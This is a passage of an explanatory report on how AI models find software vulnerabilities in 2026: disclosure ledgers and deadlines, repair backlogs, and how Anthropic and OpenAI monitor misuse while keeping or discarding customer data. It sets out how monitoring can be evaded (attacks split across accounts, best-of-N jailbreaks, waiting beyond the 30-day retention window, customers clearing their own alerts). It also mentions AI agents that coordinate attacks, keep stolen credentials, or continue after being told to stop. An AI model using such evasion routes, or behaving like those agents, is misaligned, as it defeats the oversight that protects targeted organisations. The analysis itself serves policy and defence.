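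Next, one of six outside security firms that Anthropic has hired tries to reproduce the flaw. The firm has to check both that the bug exists and that it affects security, because many bugs don't. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. All of them were real, but only 22 counted as vulnerabilities.

Someone must also check for duplicates, because two findings may have the same cause or another researcher may have already reported the flaw. For example, according to Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many findings it had reported were the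 same as others it had found.

The firm then gives the flaw its own severity rating. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. In May, reviewers examined a larger sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 of those as high or critical, so the model had rated almost a third of the real flaws too high.

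If the flaw is real and new, the project's maintainers receive a private report, with a suggested fix if Anthropic has one. They may disagree about the severity or decide that the flaw doesn't matter in practice. Otherwise, they write or adapt a fix, test it and release a new version. More people can see the details at each step:

| Step | Who can see the details | What Anthropic's public ledger shows |
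|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Anthropic | Nothing at first |
| Reproduction, duplicate check and severity rating | Anthropic and the outside firm | A fingerprint and a date, once Anthropic plans to report the flaw |
| Private report | The maintainers as well | The discovery date, status and severity ratings as well |
| Work on the fix | The same people and anyone the maintainers ask for help | Nothing more |
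| Release of the fix | Anyone who works out the flaw from the changed code | Nothing more |
| Publication | Everyone | The project, the type of flaw and usually Anthropic's analysis |

When a defender runs its own search with a restricted model, the defender decides whom to tell about any vulnerabilities it finds. The model's developer may also have a copy of the findings in its session records.

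### What a fingerprint proves

The fingerprint in the ledger is a hash, a short code calculated from a full description of the flaw. The description includes the project's name, the location of the faulty code and the steps to reproduce the problem. Changing even one letter of the description produces a completely different hash, and it is impractical to work out the description from the hash. Anthropic publishes the hash first and the description later, so anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the description has not changed.

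Carlini and colleagues used this method in April for an unfixed flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps a cloud provider's customers separate on shared hardware. They published the hash without naming the program.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or even real. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the day the hash first appeared in public. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders never see the description.

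The system therefore depends on Anthropic eventually revealing what it found. When Garrity examined the ledger in June, Anthropic had already missed its 90-day deadline for ten findings. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD flaw, although it was the only one with a CVE number in the April announcement. Anthropic did continue to publish, and by November the dashboard listed the FreeBSD flaw and many others with public CVE entries.

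### Disclosure deadlines

A deadline for publishing a flaw gives the software maker a reason to fix it. It also means that users learn of the flaw even if no fix is ready, and they may be able to reduce the danger in other ways, such as by disconnecting the affected machine. But attackers then learn of the flaw too.

OpenAI announced its disclosure rules in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), months before it opened its trusted access programme. Anthropic decided on 16 November 2026 to shorten its disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from January onwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with those in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

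| | Anthropic, flaws reported before 2027 | Anthropic, flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days | None |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | None |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | OpenAI may publish |
| If the maker does not respond | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | OpenAI may publish or inform a government body |
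| Wait between a fix and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days | None set |

Anthropic may grant a 14-day extension if a maker asks for one and is making progress. It usually accepts the maker's view of how severe a flaw is, which can decide whether the 30-day or 45-day deadline applies. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing, but it can publish without consent if the maker is unlikely to act or has not acted diligently. This flexibility helps makers with difficult repairs, but it also makes it hard for users to know how long OpenAI will keep quiet about a flaw in software they depend on.

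Anthropic made the change because the old deadlines assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. There is good evidence against the second assumption. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said the private security mailing list for the system's core had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If several honest researchers can find a flaw within weeks, an attacker with similar tools can probably find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time.

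Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, is also moving to shorter deadlines, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Unlike Anthropic, it applies the same deadline to every flaw, arguing that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

A shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more staff or working hours, though. When Anthropic announced the change, it also gave maintainers 30 extra days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. If many projects still can't keep up in 2027, Anthropic will have to grant more extensions or publish many unfixed flaws. It has said it will agree on separate schedules for software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure.

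### Closed software and what partners may share

Anthropic's policy covers other companies' closed-source software only if Anthropic is authorised to test it. In April, Carlini and colleagues examined some closed-source software offline, under the terms of its makers' bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's policy also covers commercial products, including those it uses. A security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it outside the company. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected product and can alert its own teams. This is sensible, but it may let OpenAI protect itself before the product's other customers know of the danger.

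These policies apply to flaws that the developers themselves find. A Glasswing partner that finds a flaw in its own product can normally decide for itself when to announce the flaw.

At first, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), the partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them if their involvement became known. Lawmakers and others objected that smaller organisations would be at a disadvantage without the findings. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with each other, other companies, governments, the press and the public, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported. Partners must still follow responsible disclosure standards.

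The change matters most when a flaw affects several companies' products. A partner that finds a flaw in a shared component can now warn the component's maker directly, without waiting for Anthropic. But sharing the details with more people also increases the risk of a leak.

The hypothetical water utility would face a similar choice if it confirmed the flaw in its spare controller. Neither developer's deadline would apply, because the utility found the flaw. It should send the full demonstration to the controller's maker, and could ask a national cyber agency for help if the maker didn't reply. Other utilities wouldn't need the exploit to protect themselves. A warning to restrict network access to that model of controller would give them most of the benefit and reveal much less to an attacker.

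### How many flaws the models found

Anthropic has published several totals. Each covers a different group of flaws:

| Who counted | What they counted | Period in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners | High- and critical-severity flaws | To 22 May | More than 10,000 |
| Glasswing partners that answered Anthropic's survey | Verified flaws in their own systems | April to July | At least 129,000 |
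| Anthropic | Verified flaws from its open-source scanning | April to October | 5,500 |
| Anthropic, combining the survey and its own scanning | Flaws rated high or critical so far | April to October | More than 33,000 |

The first total comes from Anthropic's May update on Glasswing. The others come from its October announcement, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported. The totals overlap, so adding them would count some flaws twice.

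The survey produced only 33 reports, and the organisations classified their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Because many partners were missing from the data, Anthropic considers the total too low and expects the real impact to be at least five times greater.

The estimate is plausible as rough arithmetic. Glasswing had about 200 members by June, so about one in six responded if each report came from a different member. But multiplying the total by six assumes that the other members found as many flaws as those that responded, which averaged almost 4,000 each. Partners with impressive results had more reason to respond, and those that joined in June had less time to search. The reported total of 129,000 is therefore more useful than the multiplied figure, although it still relies on the partners'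 own definitions of a verified flaw.

A large total is also a poor measure of danger. About a quarter of the 129,000 flaws in the combined count had been rated high or critical by October. Some of the others may not have been rated yet, and many may be minor.

### How many they fixed

The survey doesn't give an overall repair rate for Glasswing partners. Fewer than half reported how many flaws they had fixed, often because repairs were still under way. Individual partners have given better evidence. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

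The figures for open-source software are more complete. As of 2 November, the dashboard gave these totals for flaws found since November 2025:

- Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, the company's term for possible flaws that nobody has reviewed yet.
- The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent.
- Maintainers had received reports of 5,087 flaws and responded to 3,635.
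- Maintainers had released fixes for 629, about 12 percent of those reported.

The 12 percent may be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It also includes flaws that Anthropic reported only recently. In Anthropic's May count of high- and critical-severity flaws, maintainers had fixed 75 of 530, or about 14 percent. Anthropic said at the time that such flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average can't include flaws not yet fixed.

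Some of the reported flaws may not be real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them, or 63 percent, directly to maintainers without having the outside firms check them. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, but Anthropic's policy is generally to have a human researcher confirm each finding before reporting it. The dashboard's figures are hard to reconcile with this policy unless Anthropic's own staff checked many of the direct reports.

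### Evidence from European agencies

Reviews by European cyber agencies offer a partial check on the developers' claims. In November, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, reported that they had reviewed 27 software projects using several advanced models, including OpenAI models from the Daybreak programme. According to OpenAI, maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95 percent as genuine.

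This is close to the 94 percent that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed. The European figure is more persuasive in one way, because the software's maintainers judged the findings and did not work for the models' developers. But 88 is a small sample, and OpenAI does not say how many potential issues the review produced or how many of the 88 came from its own models. If the agencies sent maintainers only the most convincing issues, the models' raw output was less accurate than 95 percent.

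ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program didn't check whether someone had already used an account recovery link, so an attacker could reuse an old link to reset the password and take over the account, as Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* explains.

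In September, Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, published six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested the models' suggestions on real systems. They reported the flaws to MikroTik, which released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that these stopped the attacks it had observed. Six flaws are few beside 129,000, but this case covers the whole process, from an outside team using a restricted model on another company's product to the same team checking that the fixes worked.

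### The repair bottleneck

By May, Anthropic had concluded that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and fix flaws, since finding them was no longer the hard part. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

The queue of unfixed flaws can grow quickly. In an invented example, a model finds 200 real flaws a week and a team can fix 50. The queue grows by 150 a week and reaches 1,800 after 12 weeks. If a better model finds 400 a week and the team still fixes 50, the queue reaches 4,200 in the same time. If the model finds 200 a week and the team doubles its output to 100, the queue reaches 1,200.

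In the same example, if the team received each report immediately and fixed the oldest flaws first, it would begin to miss a 30-day deadline in the sixth week and a 90-day deadline in the eighteenth. The team could instead fix the most serious flaws first. If a quarter of the flaws were high or critical, similar to the share in Anthropic's combined count, it could fix all 50 of those each week, and the 1,800 open flaws would be less serious ones. This order is much safer, but it depends on accurate severity ratings, and attackers can sometimes combine several flaws into one attack.

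Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro explain the same problem in terms of cost. They argue that the price of running a model is only one part of the cost of a repair, which they calculate roughly as follows:

*Cost per accepted flaw = (finding candidates + checking them + preparing fixes + maintainers' review and release work) ÷ number of genuine vulnerabilities*

A cheaper model reduces only the cost of running the model. If it produces many false or duplicate reports, it raises the cost of checking. For the 112 Firefox bugs, if an expert needed between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking them all would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. That is $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities, before anyone prepares a fix. These times and wages are assumed, but they show that checking can easily cost as much as running the model.

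Large companies can pay for this work. Mozilla built its use of Mythos Preview around the systems it already had for testing Firefox, removing duplicate reports, checking fixes and releasing updates. Open-source maintainers, however, are often volunteers. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a plausible report can take up hours of a maintainer's time even if it turns out to be wrong, and that many maintainers do this work in their evenings and weekends.

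Better reports still leave maintainers with a lot of work, because they can quickly discard many bad reports but have to act on good ones. The developer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving so many poor AI-generated reports. By the spring, open-source projects were receiving many more reports that were accurate. OpenSSL's security team went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70.

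Anthropic also has a backlog. In June, Garrity estimated that the company would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidate vulnerabilities at its pace up to then, though he acknowledged that many would prove false. Since then, reported flaws have risen from about 1,600 to 5,087, but candidates have risen from 23,019 to 37,966. About 28,000 candidates have had neither an outside review nor a direct report to maintainers, so any real flaws among them stay in the software while other people's models improve.

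### Scanning and funding for open-source projects

Anthropic has responded to the shortage of reviewers partly with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to maintainers without a human check. Maintainers have to opt in, and they can choose what the scanner tests and pause the reports at any time. Anthropic recommends the service only for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Unreviewed findings have no disclosure deadline.

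Early results suggest that the reports are good enough for this. Penetration testers assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. An OpenSSL engineer said that Anthropic's reports were sometimes better than those from people, and that a working exploit let engineers verify a flaw immediately. Still, the scanner moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. It speeds up reporting for well-staffed projects but does little for overloaded ones, which probably need the most help.

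In August, Anthropic also announced the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for its models. Anthropic plans to give the money's worth of credits to organisations that help maintainers in three ways:

- Fixing known flaws in widely used projects.
- Automating scanning and repair in ways that other projects can copy.
- Redesigning software so that whole types of attack no longer work.

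These are better aims than searching for more flaws. A model can prepare a fix, write a test for it and check that the program still works, which reduces the maintainer's work. The third aim could also prevent future flaws that maintainers would otherwise have to handle one by one.

But like the credits for Glasswing members and the $10 million in credits that OpenAI set aside in February, these credits can't pay for people's work. The $4 million that Anthropic donated in April could. The Linux Foundation received $2.5 million of it for two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. The donation is about a ninth of the value of the new fund, but projects that mainly lack skilled people may benefit more from a smaller sum for wages than from a large allowance of model use.

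Anthropic began with a few large pilot grants, so it could still change the balance of its grants if these don't lead to more fixes. Pesoli and colleagues suggest a useful measure of such work, the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. By this measure, a programme that delivered a few well-tested fixes would score better than one that produced thousands of reports but took up most of the maintainers' week.

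Several groups are trying to coordinate repairs. The Linux Foundation announced its Akrites project at the end of June, and at least four other private initiatives appeared within about two months. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearing house for vulnerabilities in open-source software and American critical infrastructure. A clearing house could spare maintainers duplicate reports from different researchers, which was Torvalds's complaint. It would also hold many unfixed flaws in one place, so it would need at least as much protection as the models that found them.

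## Keeping records of use without exposing defenders' data, June to December 2026

Details of unfixed flaws can build up at a clearing house, and also on the servers of a model's developer if it keeps records of use. Those records also hold defenders' source code and network plans. Without records, however, the developer is much less likely to notice that an approved user is preparing an attack.

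Many businesses had kept their data out of such records through zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement under which the developer discards prompts and responses after processing each request. By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough for their strongest models. They disagreed at first about who should hold the records, but by September they were offering similar designs.

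### How an attack can hide in ordinary requests

A model's safeguards stay on under ZDR. A classifier can still read each request as it arrives and block it, but it can't compare the request with what the same person asked last week or from another account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect, but either question could come from a defender.

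Requests from several accounts can reveal a lot when combined. Suppose one person uses four accounts to ask about a freight company. The first request is for the name of the company's remote login software, which appears in its job adverts. The other three are about a published flaw in that software, how to recognise an affected version, and what the software records when somebody logs in.

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is preparing an attack, and that attackers are five times as likely as other users to make each of these requests. A single request then raises the chance that a user is preparing an attack to about 0.05 percent, which is far too low to act on. If the requests are independent evidence, all four together multiply the odds by 625 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5) and raise the chance to about 6 percent. That justifies a closer look, but someone has to check each alert because about 94 in 100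 would still be false.

If the developer deletes each request immediately, it never gets beyond 0.05 percent. The developer could keep a risk score instead of the text, but four low scores from four accounts wouldn't show that all the requests concerned the same freight company. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. In his view, the companies disagree about how much of the original content a developer needs besides the risk signals.

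Some attacks depend on many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic reported in September. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A developer would want to review use over a longer period to detect attacks like these. Neither company's announcement of its new system gave figures for how many more attacks the system would catch.

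### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In April, OpenAI warned that it might restrict its permissive models for customers whose use it could not see, a description that fits customers with ZDR. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days of records for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later model it named a "Covered Model", on every cloud service that offered them. This rule went further than OpenAI's warning because it also applied to a model for the general public.

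Automated systems search the stored prompts and responses for patterns of misuse. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the prompts or responses. If the systems flag a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data. When customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the records stay with the cloud host.

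The rule changed little for most users, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It mattered to organisations with ZDR, but according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, they can turn on retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. A security team could therefore use a Covered Model for some work and an older model under ZDR for its most sensitive work.

ZDR had always allowed Anthropic to keep some data. It doesn't cover features that need storage, so the company keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and keeps batches of requests for 29 days. It may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. This exception is a particular concern for defenders, because their work resembles an attack and is more likely to be flagged. If the hypothetical water utility's conversation about its controller flaw were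 flagged, Anthropic could still have the details on file while other plants were waiting for a fix.

Customers generally accepted the reason for the 30-day rule but found the rule hard to accommodate, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. If a business lets another company hold its data, it may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Strict rules govern who may see some information, such as privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, so having a reviewer at Anthropic read it could be a problem even if the data never leaked. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that such retention is awkward to approve under EU data protection law.

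In an August risk report, Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but acknowledged that it would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, about a week after that report, OpenAI made clear it would not follow. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related requests while still letting customers have ZDR. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw it as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

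OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two places to keep the content. Customers with zero data retention keep it on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's employees do not have. In both cases, automated systems scan the content for signs such as repeated attempts to get past the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop.

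If the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Its employees can't open the content even then. The customer investigates using its own records and can send OpenAI the relevant conversations if it wants to appeal. The one exception to these limits, which applies to ZDR in general, is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, because the law requires it to report such material.

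Under this arrangement, if a customer ignores an alert, OpenAI could suspend the account and leave the customer to explain. But it would have to decide without seeing the evidence, and most alerts may be false. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI had given little detail about how it would handle them.

The preview also left open how the system could use the customer's key without letting OpenAI's employees use it too. The system needs the key because software can't search encrypted text for most kinds of misuse without decrypting it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses possible methods in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. One is confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator can't inspect. Another is remote attestation, in which the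 hardware produces signed evidence of which program is running. A customer could check that evidence before releasing its key.

Even with these methods, the customer has to trust the maker of the hardware and know that the approved program doesn't send out more than it should. Each software update changes the program, so someone has to check it again. Tetali lists software updates as an unsolved problem, along with appeals and where to set the boundaries of trust.

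OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, when it also planned to start rolling out the system. It is unclear whether the paper appeared. To settle the main doubts, it would need to specify where decryption takes place, who can change the monitoring software, and exactly what information reaches OpenAI. The Next Web noted that until such a paper was available, outsiders couldn't check that the system traced patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content.

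### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, less than three months after its rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that would let customers hold the records themselves. It said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until the system was ready. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstated the change. The Stack explained that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can do so in their own cloud accounts.

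Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS on 23 November. It works as follows:

1. Prompts and responses go to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Google. Anthropic and the cloud host then delete their temporary copies. The 30-day requirement still applies, as Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported.
2. The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps a log of access. Holding the keys doesn't let its staff browse the records, though. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation, the records can include the model's reasoning and are in a protected format that the customer's own team can't read directly.
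3. Monitoring software looks for patterns across the stored conversations, in what Metz describes as occasional 15-minute scans. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud host runs the software, so the data stays in its environment.
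4. When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, says this contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. It doesn't contain the prompts or responses. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the conversations.
5. The customer's security team reviews the flagged conversations, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic.

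The customer may need separate logs for this review, because the Safety Case only identifies the conversations and staff can't read the stored records directly. A company that kept no logs for privacy reasons would then have to start keeping them.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a flag. EFS doesn't replace the company's usage rules or the safeguards that act on each request as it arrives, so Anthropic could presumably restrict an account after repeated alerts. Like OpenAI, it would have to act without reading the conversations.

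On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests sent through the Messages API, the standard way for a program to send a request to Claude. But according to Exame, it doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batches of requests or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts long-running agents. Defenders who want an agent to work through a large body of code may therefore have to run it on their own systems to get the full protection.

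More than 100 customers helped develop EFS, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of an industry group for large institutions helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. These customers can afford the staff to manage encryption keys and investigate alerts. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and expects the extra storage fees to be trivial, but the staff time could be a significant expense for a small utility or software project.

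### The four arrangements compared

The table uses Anthropic's 30-day rule as the example of developer retention.

| | Developer retention | Zero retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | Anthropic or the cloud host | Nobody after processing, with exceptions such as flagged content | The customer, or OpenAI using the customer's keys | The customer |
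| For how long? | 30 days; longer if flagged | No storage by default | Not specified in the preview | 30 days |
| Who controls the keys? | Eligible customers can add their own | No stored content to encrypt | The customer | The customer |
| What does the software compare? | Requests over time | Nothing; it checks each request separately | Related requests over time | Requests over time |
| What can the developer see after a flag? | The conversation, through approved reviewers | Flagged content in some cases | Type and severity of the activity | An alert and information about the case, without the conversation |
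| Who reviews the flag? | The developer | The developer, if it keeps the content | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer, which reports back |
| What if the customer ignores it? | The developer can investigate and act | The developer can still block requests or act on the account | OpenAI can act on the signal | Not explained in the announcement |

Both new designs offer much better privacy than developer retention and should detect more than zero retention would. But they give the developer less evidence about a suspicious customer, which matters most when the developer can't trust the customer to investigate itself.

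### When the customer reviews its own conduct

Customer-held review works well when the customer is the victim, as when a thief uses a bank's account. The bank wants to know, and its security team can tell more easily than Anthropic whether an employee was really working at three in the morning.

A customer has good reason to stop an agent that breaks into the customer's own database, but less reason to admit that the agent broke into someone else's, because that could lead to a lawsuit. The victim may not know about the intrusion, as in Anthropic's July incidents.

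If an employee misuses the model, the outcome depends on who gets the alert. A large bank can send it to a team that monitors employees and has no connection to the suspect. At the hypothetical water utility, the person testing the controller might be the only one qualified to judge an alert about the test. The utility could ask its IT manager or an outside firm to review these alerts, but the outside firm would then learn about the unfixed flaw.

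The most serious case is an organisation that lied to get access. Its reviewer can mark every alert as authorised testing. Under developer retention, someone at Anthropic could open the conversation and compare it with the work the organisation had permission to do. With EFS, Anthropic would know only the type of harm and a few other details.

Those details might be enough to catch a law firm that starts writing exploits. They would be much less useful in a trusted access programme, where writing exploits may be approved work. An honest penetration tester and a criminal posing as one would both generate alerts for exploit development, and both would say that the system's owner had agreed to the test. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know which system each one attacked and whether its owner gave permission. The developer can't read the conversation, even though it may identify the system.

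OpenAI could pressure a dishonest customer by suspending its account until it shared the conversations. But an honest tester would face the same pressure, and might have to reveal a client's unfixed flaw to regain access. According to Gogia, Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. He adds that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. That is acceptable when a well-staffed company is investigating a stolen account, but it's a poor safeguard when the company itself is misusing the model.

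A developer could, for example, require high-risk customers to let an independent auditor compare a sample of flagged conversations with the owners' written authorisation. The auditor would tell the developer only whether the work stayed within that authorisation. Neither company's announcement includes such a requirement. The audit would also give another party access to unfixed flaws.

Records are also useful after an incident, because investigators can return to them once they know what to look for. Anthropic discovered its July incidents by reviewing its own test runs. Under EFS, Anthropic's staff could not review a customer's conversations in this way. They would have to rely on automated monitoring, and the customer might have deleted anything older than 30 days. An attacker who waited five weeks between steps could escape the 30-day comparison under either of Anthropic's arrangements.

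### The position in December 2026

Neither new system was clearly in general use by the start of December. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) was in public beta for eligible organisations, and support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come. Completing the EFS request form did not guarantee access. OpenAI had begun providing Private Safety Processing to early customers, reportedly including Microsoft and the data company Databricks, but it is unclear how far it had extended the system.

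OpenAI continued to offer ZDR to eligible customers that used its most advanced models. Metz reported that it was also running early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model was processing them. This would protect defenders against a dishonest employee or an intruder at OpenAI. But any classifier that reads the conversation would have to run inside the hidden environment, or the company would lose the safeguards it applies to each request.

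Anthropic still required 30-day retention by default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the requirement depends on the model used, so membership in the Cyber Verification Program does not by itself exempt defenders who use a Covered Model such as Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

The main exemption temporarily let eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for "their own internal business applications" while they moved to EFS. Some products built on Claude could offer the same option to their customers. Anthropic could withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. If Anthropic considered the utility eligible, the utility's analysis of a program from its own office computer would seem to qualify as internal work. A security firm testing a client's network has a weaker claim to the exemption.

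The temporary exemption did not cover the Mythos models, whose users needed Anthropic's express permission for ZDR. EFS covers both Mythos and Fable, according to Metz, so an approved Mythos user that also qualified for EFS could keep the 30 days of records in its own cloud account.

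## Graded safeguards and how they were tested, August to December 2026

Safeguards limit what an approved user can do, while records of use help a developer investigate that user after something looks wrong. At first, Anthropic's verification programme had a single relaxed setting for all the defenders it approved. OpenAI divided its programme into two named tiers in August 2026, and Anthropic introduced three in October. Both companies tested their models under the new settings, but they used attack tasks, which reveal little about everyday defence.

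### From one exemption to several tiers

In April, the early version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let users request an adjustment through a form, *Cyber Use Case*, if their security work kept triggering blocks. By July, the programme covered dual-use work on Opus and Sonnet models but not on Mythos, according to Anthropic's help page. The programme gave no exemptions for prohibited activities such as writing ransomware, according to Cycode, a software security company that joined it.

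A single exemption is simple to run, but it gives a hospital employee who analyses malware the same permissions as a firm that breaks into networks for its clients. The firm can't do its job without permissions that the employee doesn't need, and giving the employee those permissions makes the employee's account much more useful to a thief. With several tiers, the developer can match both the permissions and the vetting to each user's work.

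Anthropic also wanted more defenders to have Mythos. In June, it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release abilities like Mythos's widely. In the meantime, it planned to offer them to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks, and it did so on 6 October, when it merged Project Glasswing into the verification programme.

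### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI introduced its tiers on 10 August. One tier, Daybreak Blue, gives members general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the separate screening that blocks some security requests from the public. OpenAI recommends this tier to most defenders for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Sol itself still refuses some requests, such as penetration tests of live systems.

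Blue members still get a powerful model. OpenAI treated Sol as "High" in cyber capability, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also reports that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, up from two of ten for GPT-5.5.

Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained for security work. Members can use them to research vulnerabilities, confirm that exploits work, and do penetration testing and red teaming. Red requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*. Customers' programs can request the tier's model by a general name, so OpenAI can switch to a newer model without customers having to change their software.

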